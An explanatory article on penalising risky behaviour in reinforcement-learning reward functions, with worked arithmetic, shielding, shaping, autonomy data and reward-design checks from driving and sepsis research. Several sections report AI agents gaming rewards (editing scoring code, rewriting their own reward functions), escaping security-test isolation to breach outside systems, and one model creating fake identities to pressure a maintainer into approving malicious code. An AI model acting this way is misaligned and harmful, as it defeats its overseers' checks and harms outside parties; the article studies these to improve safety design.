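# Designing rewards that penalise risky behaviour in agents that share an environment with people

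## What does it mean to penalise risky behaviour?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule gives it a number, and training makes the behaviour that earned high numbers more frequent. Engineers have trained game players and walking robots this way, and they now use it on language models that run code or handle email for someone. Nobody gives the agent a list of dos and don'ts, so if the score counts speed but leaves out the people in the corridor, training tends to produce a fast agent that is safe around people only by luck. Penalising risky behaviour means taking points off the score when the agent does harm or acts in a way that could easily do harm.

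The *state* is the situation at one moment. For a delivery robot, this is its position, speed and sensor readings. An *action* is one thing the agent can do in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the *reward function*, or scoring rule, returns a single number called the *reward*. A *run* is one complete attempt at the task. The *policy* is how the agent chooses an action in each state. Textbooks mostly use the same letters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), for example, uses s for state, a for action, r for reward and π for policy.

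Training looks for the policy with the highest *return* on average, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write it as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its face value. So does a penalty, which means that a heavy discount makes late harms cheap.

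*Risky behaviour* is conduct with a material chance of harm to people or their property, whether or not harm follows. A robot that drives too fast through a hospital ward is behaving riskily even if a nurse jumps out of its way in time. *Undesirable behaviour*, more broadly, is anything that the designers or the people affected would reject if they saw it. A *shared environment* is a physical or digital place where people and an agent act at the same time and affect one another, such as a hospital ward, a road or a company's file server.

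### The penalised reward

The simplest penalised reward function has two parts:

R(s, a, s′) = R_task(s, a, s′) − C × 1[bad event]

Here s′ is the state that follows the action, and R_task is the reward for the job itself. The indicator 1[bad event] equals 1 if the bad event happened on that step and 0 otherwise. The penalty weight C is the number of points subtracted for each bad event. Without discounting, the average return is the average task return minus C times the average number of bad events per run.

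Suppose a hospital robot earns 10 points for delivering medicines and loses 1 point a minute. The short route takes 4 minutes through a busy corridor, where the robot has a 5% chance of hitting someone. The long route takes 9 minutes and is safe. Without a collision penalty, the short route scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the long route scores 10 − 9 = 1, so the robot learns to take the busy corridor every time. With a penalty of C points for a collision, the short route scores 6 − 0.05C on average.

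| Collision penalty C | Short route | Long route | Route with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | short |
| 50 | 3.5 | 1 | short |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 200 | −4 | 1 | long |

The long route earns 5 points less than the short one but avoids 0.05 collisions per trip, so the robot switches to it once the collision penalty C exceeds 5 / 0.05 = 100. At a penalty of 99, the short route still scores higher, 1.05 to 1, and the robot keeps hitting someone on one trip in twenty. This is the correct policy under the reward function as written. How to choose C is a separate problem.

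The example is simpler than a real hospital. It has only two routes, so the penalty either changes the robot's choice or has no effect. A real robot could also slow down or keep a wider distance, and a penalty would shift those by degrees. The example also treats the 5% as known, whereas in training the agent has to learn that figure from collisions, preferably simulated ones.

The bad event in the formula can be the harm itself, such as a collision, or conduct that risks it, such as entering the busy corridor. A penalty of more than 5 points for each trip through the corridor changes the route just as a collision penalty above 100 does, because 5% of 100 is 5. During learning, however, the agent receives the corridor penalty on every trip and the collision penalty on only one trip in twenty, on average. About 36% of batches of twenty trips will contain no collision, and an agent that learns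 from such a batch will have seen nothing wrong with the short route.

To penalise conduct, the designer has to know beforehand which conduct is dangerous. The penalty also applies when nobody is at risk, unless the designer writes in an exception. The corridor penalty, for example, applies at three in the morning, when the corridor is empty. Neither kind of penalty covers a harm that nobody wrote into the formula, such as a robot parked across a fire door.

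### Constraints, blocks and shaping rewards

Designers have other ways to keep an agent out of trouble, and some of them look like penalties on paper.

A *hard constraint* sets a limit on risk that the policy must meet, however much task reward it loses by doing so. Suppose the hospital allows at most one collision per hundred trips. The best policy under that limit takes the short route at random on one trip in five, which gives a 1% collision rate and an average task return of 2. (A hospital would more likely set the limit at zero, but this example makes the arithmetic easier to see.) No penalty weight makes this mix the only best policy. The robot always takes the short route if the weight is below 100 and never takes it if the weight is above 100. At exactly 100, every mix scores the same.

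*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper about deep learning in general, gives an example in which no penalty weight produces the right answer. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is the point where sin x equals ε. Replacing the constraint with a penalty of weight c means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which obeys the limit but gives the worst possible result on the task. If c equals 1, 0 and π/2 tie for the minimum, and the right answer is still not a minimum.

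Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalties on grounds of accountability, which may matter more in a shared environment than their geometric objection. Raising a stated limit from one collision in a hundred to two is a visible decision that someone can contest, whereas lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect and pass for routine tuning. They accept penalties where the quantity is a soft preference or one aim among several, and they concede that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may still break it on new data.

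A *block* restricts or changes the agent's actions and can leave the reward unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues built theirs as a "shield", a separate program that either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The shield has to intervene before danger is apparent, just as a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. In their worked example, a water tank holds 100 litres and its valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

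When the shield replaces an action, the designer must still decide what reward to give the rejected action. One option that Alshiekh and colleagues discuss is a negative reward, which teaches the agent that the action was unsafe without an accident having to happen. The agent is then penalised purely for its conduct. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop choosing the action, so the shield has to stay on after training.

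*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares penalties with shields in a small grid, where an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into lava. The agent with only the penalty reached a reasonable score but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, while the shielded agents rarely did. The penalty was no larger than the reward for reaching the goal, so the test does not show how an agent would behave under a heavier penalty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that methods which penalise violations through the reward often work in practice but cannot prove that the agent is safe at any given moment. A shield can provide that proof if it has a sound model of everything in the environment that affects safety, which is much harder to build for a corridor full of visitors than for a water tank.

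*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, and penalties where the agent can recover from a violation or is still exploring in simulation. It advises using both in practice, with penalties during training and a filter on the actions once the agent is running.

A *shaping reward* is easy to confuse with a penalty because both are extra terms in the reward function, but a shaping reward is meant only to speed up learning. A robot that earns points solely on delivery may wander for a long time before it first reaches the ward, so a designer adds rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential,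 and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step.

The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the ward in metres, and the robot starts 80 metres away. Each step adds the new potential and subtracts the old one, so the intermediate potentials cancel and either route earns 80 extra points. The scores become 86 and 81, still 5 apart. Ng and colleagues also showed that an added reward of any other form may change which policy is best, unless one knows more about the environment. This is a fault in a reward meant only as a hint. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) notes that hand-written bonuses for subgoals often have this fault and can mislead the agent into a worse policy. A collision penalty, however, is meant to change which policy is best.

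### Reward hacking

The reward function that designers write is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what they want. *Reward hacking* is earning a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Devidze repeats a textbook example in which a robot that earns points for collecting rubbish creates more rubbish to collect.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early real case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire,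 rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. Language-model agents have since done much the same with software tests, by editing the code that scores them instead of solving the problem.

A penalty for each crash would have addressed only part of the boat's behaviour. It might have lowered the score from circling, or just taught the boat to circle without crashing, but the game would still not have directly rewarded completing the course. The hospital robot is different because it does deliver the medicines when it takes the short route. Its behaviour is risky but isn't reward hacking, so penalising what the reward leaves out addresses the problem directly.

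OpenAI also raised the concern that a penalty learned in one setting may be too small in another. An agent might infer its reward function from many racing games in which leaving the road carries only a small penalty, and then treat leaving the road as a minor matter where the consequences are more serious.

### Autonomy

*Autonomy* is how much an agent does, for how long and with what permissions, before a person checks it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator at the lowest to observer at the highest. At the fourth level, the agent turns to the user when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval. At the fifth, the user can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs on tests. Even a mediocre agent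 has a lot of autonomy if someone leaves it running overnight.

An agent's autonomy is also separate from the risk of its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to rate nearly a million agent actions for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The risk scale measured the potential consequences of something going wrong. Moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and 7.6. About 0.8% of all the actions looked irreversible. These ratings are Claude's estimates, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulated.

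The same study, with data from late 2025 and early 2026, found that newer users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They had moved from approving each step beforehand to intervening when something looked wrong. Intervening at that point can undo a bad edit to a file but not an email that a customer has already received.

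## Why revise the reward as agents gain autonomy?

When a person approves every step an agent takes, gaps in the reward function do little harm, because the person stops the dangerous actions it fails to penalise. When the person checks less often, more of those actions take effect. There are five main arguments for revising the reward as autonomy grows, some calling for larger penalties and others for different ones.

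### How far autonomy has grown

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures agents' capabilities by their *time horizon*, which is the length of task they complete successfully half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

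METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

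These figures are rough. In January METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%. A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can act alone. The tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, which real work often lacks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that agents inside those companies complete much shorter tasks than the charts suggest.

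How much freedom people give agents is measured separately. Anthropic's study of its coding agent, which supplied the approval rates above, also timed each turn from when the agent started work to when it stopped. The median was about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December.

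People were also involved in some way in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. All this evidence comes from one company, whose users were changing as fast as its product. A later Anthropic analysis found that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Long unsupervised stretches are still rare, but they have grown longer and there are many more agents.

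### Harms that the reward leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Breaking the vase does not reduce the reward, so the robot will probably learn to do it if that is even slightly quicker than going around. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the robot could also damage sockets and walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible disruption.

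A reward that omits something people care about, such as keeping a vase intact, needs fixing at any level of autonomy. Greater autonomy makes this more important because an agent with more permissions can affect more of the things the reward omits. When a system only makes recommendations, a person can notice the vase before acting on them, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a system that controls machinery directly can do harm that people cannot always correct or oversee.

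Language-model agents have the same problem when designers score only the end result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that scoring this way leaves the agent's intermediate steps unconstrained.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted an older set of small grid-based safety tests to text and trained language models on them. The agents received a visible reward, while the researchers measured safety separately with a hidden score. Training reliably raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The same pattern appeared in models of up to 14 billion parameters, although models of that size are small for 2026.

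### Situations that nobody tested

A reward can also work in the place where its designers tuned it and fail somewhere else. With a collision penalty of 200, the hospital robot chose the safe 9-minute route over the 4-minute route through the busy corridor. If the hospital's owner trains the robot with the same reward in a second building, where the safe route takes 20 minutes, that route scores 10 − 20 = −10 and the busy corridor scores 6 − 0.05 × 200 = −4. The robot therefore goes back to using the corridor, where it hits someone on one trip in twenty. The penalty would have to exceed (6 + 10) / 0.05 = 320 to make it choose the safe route.

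This differs from a case where the reward is right but the agent's habits don't transfer to a new setting. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose methods suit an office but might be dangerous on a factory floor. Practice in the factory could correct those methods if the reward penalises the danger. More practice in the second hospital would only make the hospital robot more likely to take the busy corridor.

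An agent that works for longer and in more places will meet more situations of both kinds. Nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent, so there is much less experience with agents in medicine or finance. One response is inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind.

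### Stronger agents and faulty rewards

A weak agent may never discover that a reward has a fault worth exploiting. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger agents do. They used four simulations:

- road traffic, with a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers
- a government that sets social-distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic
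- insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes
- the Atari game Riverraid

Across the four, they wrote nine faulty proxy rewards and paired each with a true reward that expressed the real aim. They trained agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward. To make agents stronger, they mainly used larger neural networks, the largest being 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

On five of the nine proxies, stronger agents scored lower on the true reward. On four of those five, the score dropped suddenly when a larger network adopted a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, the true aim included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, so the many cars already on the highway no longer had to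 slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped car unable to continue their journey.

In the pandemic simulation, the proxy reward left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before clear signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues thought the public might not have accepted such early restrictions.

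These proxies were not obviously wrong, since in most cases the proxy and the true reward tended to rise and fall together, though less closely in the trained agent than early in training. Someone who tested only small networks would have seen acceptable behaviour and had little warning of the change. Stronger agents did not always do worse. With one Riverraid proxy, which rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew more skilfully and also scored more points in the real game.

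The agents in that 2022 paper were far simpler than today's language models, and later tests have had mixed results. *SpecBench* (2026) had coding agents write software to pass a set of public tests, then also scored the software on hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the public tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. The paper measures reward hacking by the gap between the two scores, which shrank as capability rose but did not reach zero even for the strongest models.

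This conflicts with the pattern Pan and colleagues found, but the experiments differ. Pan and colleagues trained their agents on the faulty reward, while *SpecBench* compared existing language models. A more capable model is also better at working out what the specification is for.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning itself affects how often models exploit their rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an exploit rate of 0.6% for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model given further reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison suggestive, and warns against inferring a general effect of model size from rates measured on different models and tasks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) did find a size threshold in one environment, where hacking appeared only in models that also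 showed measurable skill at reasoning about how the evaluator would score them.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software set-up. METR added that the wording of the prompts can affect cheating rates.

The evidence that training harder on a faulty reward produces more reward hacking is stronger than the evidence that more capable models hack more, though even the stronger evidence comes from few controlled comparisons. The link between training and hacking still matters for autonomy because reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding, where people now give agents the longest tasks.

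### More unchecked actions

Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harm in n unchecked actions is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Unchecked actions | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

In practice, an agent's actions are rarely independent. A coding agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may take fifty harmful actions in a row and then none for a month. For the same average rate of harm, this clustering makes harm-free runs more likely but makes harmful runs worse.

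Longer runs already bring more penalties, so it is less obvious that the reward has to change. Suppose a precaution lowers the reward by 0.01 points per action and cuts the risk of harm per action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Without discounting, the precaution raises the expected total reward if the penalty for harm exceeds about 101 points (0.01 / 0.000099), whether the run has 100 actions or 10,000.

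The total risk of harm rises with the number of actions in a run. If a hospital tolerates a 1% chance of harm per run, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per action is acceptable for runs of 100 actions. For runs of 10,000 actions, the risk per action has to fall to about 1 in a million. A penalty of 90 points would not make the agent take the precaution that lowers the risk this far, so the hospital would have to raise the penalty or set a hard limit.

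Removing the supervisor also lets through mistakes that the reward never penalised. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful once in 1,000 actions and a supervisor stops nine attempts in ten. If the penalty applies only to actual harm, the agent is penalised for only a tenth of its harmful attempts during training. Without the supervisor, the rate of harm rises tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 actions to 1 in 1,000. Designers can prepare for this by also penalising the attempts that the supervisor stopped, or by making the harm penalty ten times larger.

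In longer runs, more time can also pass between a mistake and its consequence. With a discount factor of 0.999, a penalty that arrives 5,000 steps after the action that caused it is discounted to less than 1% of its original value.

### People cannot be reset

A simulator can be reset after every run, but when an agent keeps learning among people, some results of the actions it tries are permanent. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Learning that penalty from experience would be too late, so the designers have to teach it to the robot beforehand, in simulation or from examples, or block the action.

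People's needs also change while the agent is working. When users interrupted Anthropic's coding agent, 5% of the interruptions were to change the requirements mid-task, and another 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude classified the reasons, and the data cover only coding. Most such changes call for a new instruction, and an agent that follows instructions well can adapt without any change to its reward.

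The reward has to change when the old penalties no longer match what bothers people in the environment. Suppose designers penalise a hospital robot for entering a room without beeping, and its ward then starts taking patients who need quiet. The designers should now shrink or replace that penalty.

A penalty can work against the people it should protect. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalised for any difference between the present state of the environment and its initial state would resist changes made by others. If a nurse moved the chairs, a robot with this penalty would have a reason to move them back.

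### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent left an isolated security test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) lists later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google, also from security tests. Anthropic found three cases after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000, which shows that even a low rate produces incidents when a company runs this many tests. It disclosed a fourth case in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

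In most of these tests, the agent was assigned to break into a practice target, which may explain why some agents broke into real ones when the isolation failed. A case in Australia is harder to explain that way. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), the agent breached a government portal in June while researching public spending on medicines. The portal held aggregate statistics, and the Australian government said no personal information had been accessed.

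In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic found it very hard to steer the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. The company says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

None of these accounts shows that a faulty reward function caused the behaviour, but they are consistent with training that rewarded finishing the task and did not penalise overstepping its limits strongly enough. Poor isolation also explains much of what happened, and some critics of the industry blame the incidents mainly on security lapses.

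### Larger penalties or different ones

A laboratory that decides to penalise risk more as its agents gain autonomy could multiply the existing penalties or write new ones. Multiplying them would not protect the vase, because the current penalty for breaking it is zero. It would solve the problem at the second hospital, where the reward already counts collisions but gives them too little weight.

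Pan and colleagues' results suggest how much the difference matters. Their nine proxies fall into three groups by type of fault.

| Fault in the proxy | Number of proxies | True reward fell with stronger agents |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing quantity | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured in only part of the environment | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights caused damage in one of four cases, and the other faults caused damage in four of five. The researchers picked these nine faults by hand, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often each kind occurs in practice. But they suggest that correcting the weights would have left most of the harmful faults in place. In the merging example, increasing the weight on average speed would have rewarded the agent even more for stopping the car.

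Larger penalties are easiest to justify when the reward already measures the right harm and the agent will now take many more unchecked actions. When an agent has new permissions or works among new people, designers have more reason to suspect that a penalty is missing or measures the wrong thing. Increasing the old penalties may then make the agent avoid useful work while leaving the new danger unpenalised.

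### Permissions, judgement and the risks of revision

Many of the harms in the 2026 incidents can be remedied without changing the reward. India's cybersecurity agency urged developers to restrict agents' internet access and test them in simulated environments, according to Yeni Safak's *India’s cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems*. An agent without internet access cannot enter a stranger's server, however it was trained, whereas a penalty only makes the attempt less likely. Removing the permission is therefore the better remedy for anything an agent never needs to do.

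But permissions are too coarse for much of the work people want agents to do. An agent that answers customers' emails needs permission to send email, and the same permission covers a helpful reply and an abusive one. The hospital robot likewise needs access to corridors. Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. The Indian agency said none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions themselves. Designers still need a reward that shapes what an agent does within its permissions and makes it less likely to exploit a mistake in them.

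Another objection is that a list of penalties will always be incomplete, so laboratories should train agents to have general good judgement. There is some evidence that this can work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (the model's September 2026 launch announcement) describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports Anthropic's claim that its Opus 5.5 model tried to get round boundaries about 85% less often than past models.

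Both figures come from the companies that sell the models, and OpenAI designed its test in response to the Hugging Face attack, so the test may miss other kinds of overstepping. Later the same month, OpenAI delayed the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour. Readers can't tell from the two figures whether new penalties or something else produced the improvement.

When METR asked models to design new evaluations in its November tests, its staff judged none of the results useful, which is another reason for caution. Judgement about research differs from judgement about harm, but a program cannot easily check either, which makes reinforcement learning harder to apply. Training for good judgement also requires some way to score conduct, so the problem becomes building a good grader instead of listing forbidden events.

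Revising the reward by adding a penalty can open a new loophole or spoil behaviour that used to be safe, and it may not remove what the agent has already learned. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In new tasks, the models sometimes rewrote their own reward functions, though in fewer than 1% of cases. Retraining them not to game the earlier tasks did not eliminate the behaviour. The review considers this weak evidence because the training was so artificial, but the experiment suggests that designers should look for faults in a reward before an agent has learned to exploit them.

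## How can faults in a reward function be found before the agent acts?

A reward function is a formula, so designers can work out much of what it will encourage before the agent encounters people. They can calculate the scores for a few imagined runs, or ask people who know the workplace what could go wrong. They can also have a program search a simulator for situations in which the reward leads to bad behaviour.

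### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They studied ten of them in detail, often writing to their authors, and developed eight checks for a reward function. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks in this table has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

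| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not for results, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers clearly did this |
| Order of preference | The run that people agree is worse gets the higher return | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A gamble raises the average return at odds that people would reject | All 9 rewards allowed more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
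| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents repeat bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | The formula omits an outcome that people care about | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
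| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out details such as the discount factor or what ends a run | 9 of 10 papers |

Most of the checks need only the reward formula, but checking for loopholes requires watching a trained agent, at least in simulation. In one mild case, a racing car always kept to the centre of the track, even where another line was faster, because it was rewarded for staying there.

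That reward is also an example of unsafe shaping. Another paper penalised changing lanes, which encourages tidy driving but also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied in detail kept its hints separate from its true reward, or discussed whether the hints were the kind that Ng and colleagues had proved harmless.

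A reward for a self-driving car has a missing attribute if, for example, it measures progress but not passengers' comfort, because the car can then brake and accelerate harshly without penalty. It has a redundant attribute if it penalises both collisions and repair costs, because it then counts the same damage twice.

Trial-and-error design is a warning sign because it fits the reward to one training method and one set of roads. The reward may then fail elsewhere, as the hospital robot's penalty did in the second building. Trial-and-error design is also common outside driving. Knox's later lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, report a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward this way.

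To check whether reward functions rank outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Hardly anyone would prefer the crash, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave it the higher return. In the reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress earned 1 point and a collision that wrecked the car subtracted 0.00002. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway scored about 501 points and staying parked scored 0.

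### How many crashes a reward allows

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still encourage reckless driving. In an example from Knox's slides, a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points per trip, more than a parked car. The risk-tolerance check finds the *indifference point*, the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have the same average return.

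One of the two rewards that passed the crash-versus-parked test came from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a simulated car to cross intersections. It took off 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and added 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing covers about 20 metres in 4 seconds, that a crash happens halfway, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit. This gives three returns:

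- success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- staying parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1
- crash: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

If q is the probability of a crash, driving and staying parked are equal when

0.8(1 − q) − 10.1q = −1

so q = 1.8 / 10.9, or about 16.5%. Under this reward, the car does better by driving than by staying parked as long as it crashes on fewer than about one attempt in six.

At the indifference point, the chance of success is 0.835 and the chance of a crash is 0.165, which gives about 5.06 successful crossings per crash (0.835 / 0.165). Adding the half crossing that ends in the crash gives 5.56 crossings of 20 metres each, or one crash about every 110 metres.

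The most cautious of the nine rewards, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, had its indifference point at one crash every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for all drivers of that age by 37. The crash rate at the LeTS-Drive indifference point is 2,000 times this estimate.

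By that estimate, the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km, or once every 100,000 crossings of the intersection. A successful crossing earns 1.8 points more than staying parked, so the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 before driving below even this low standard scored worse than staying parked.

The comparison is rough because the human figures cover ordinary driving, an intersection is more dangerous per metre than an open road, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

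The result also depends on parts of the reward unrelated to collisions, so a designer who checked only the collision penalty would miss their effect. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds at intersections where the car's view was blocked. If the other assumptions stay the same, the car loses 3 points for waiting there instead of 1, and the indifference point rises to a crash on 35% of attempts.

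Low collision penalties have a practical purpose. A car that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly, and under a heavy penalty it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. With either method, the true value still has to pass the check.

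The same calculation works for a language-model agent because it needs only three scores. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for finishing a task, 0 for stopping to ask the user, and −5 for deleting a file the user needed. Going ahead scores better on average than stopping whenever the chance of deleting such a file is below one in six.

Checking whether a reward function ranks outcomes as people would covers only the outcomes that someone thinks to compare. For example, comparing a crash with staying parked doesn't show how the reward treats a car that passes close to cyclists. People must also agree on which outcome is worse and how much risk is acceptable, and Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a reward serves everyone it affects. Even a sound reward can't guarantee a safe agent, because training may not find the best policy.

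### Hazard analysis for sepsis treatment

Safety engineers usually start by asking what could go wrong in the workplace. Researchers at the University of York and Imperial College London applied this approach to programs that recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but the right doses are hard to judge.

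In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) first mapped the steps of treatment, from screening the patient to the nurse giving the drug. A team of two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant then checked the steps against five guidewords: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. The method derives from one used in chemical plants.

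For vasopressors, the team used the guidewords to identify six hazards, such as giving no drug or giving the wrong one. They concentrated on sudden changes between consecutive doses. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse and a sharp increase can disturb the heart's rhythm. The team listed 19 possible causes of sudden dose changes, including a kinked tube and a reward function that was too coarse.

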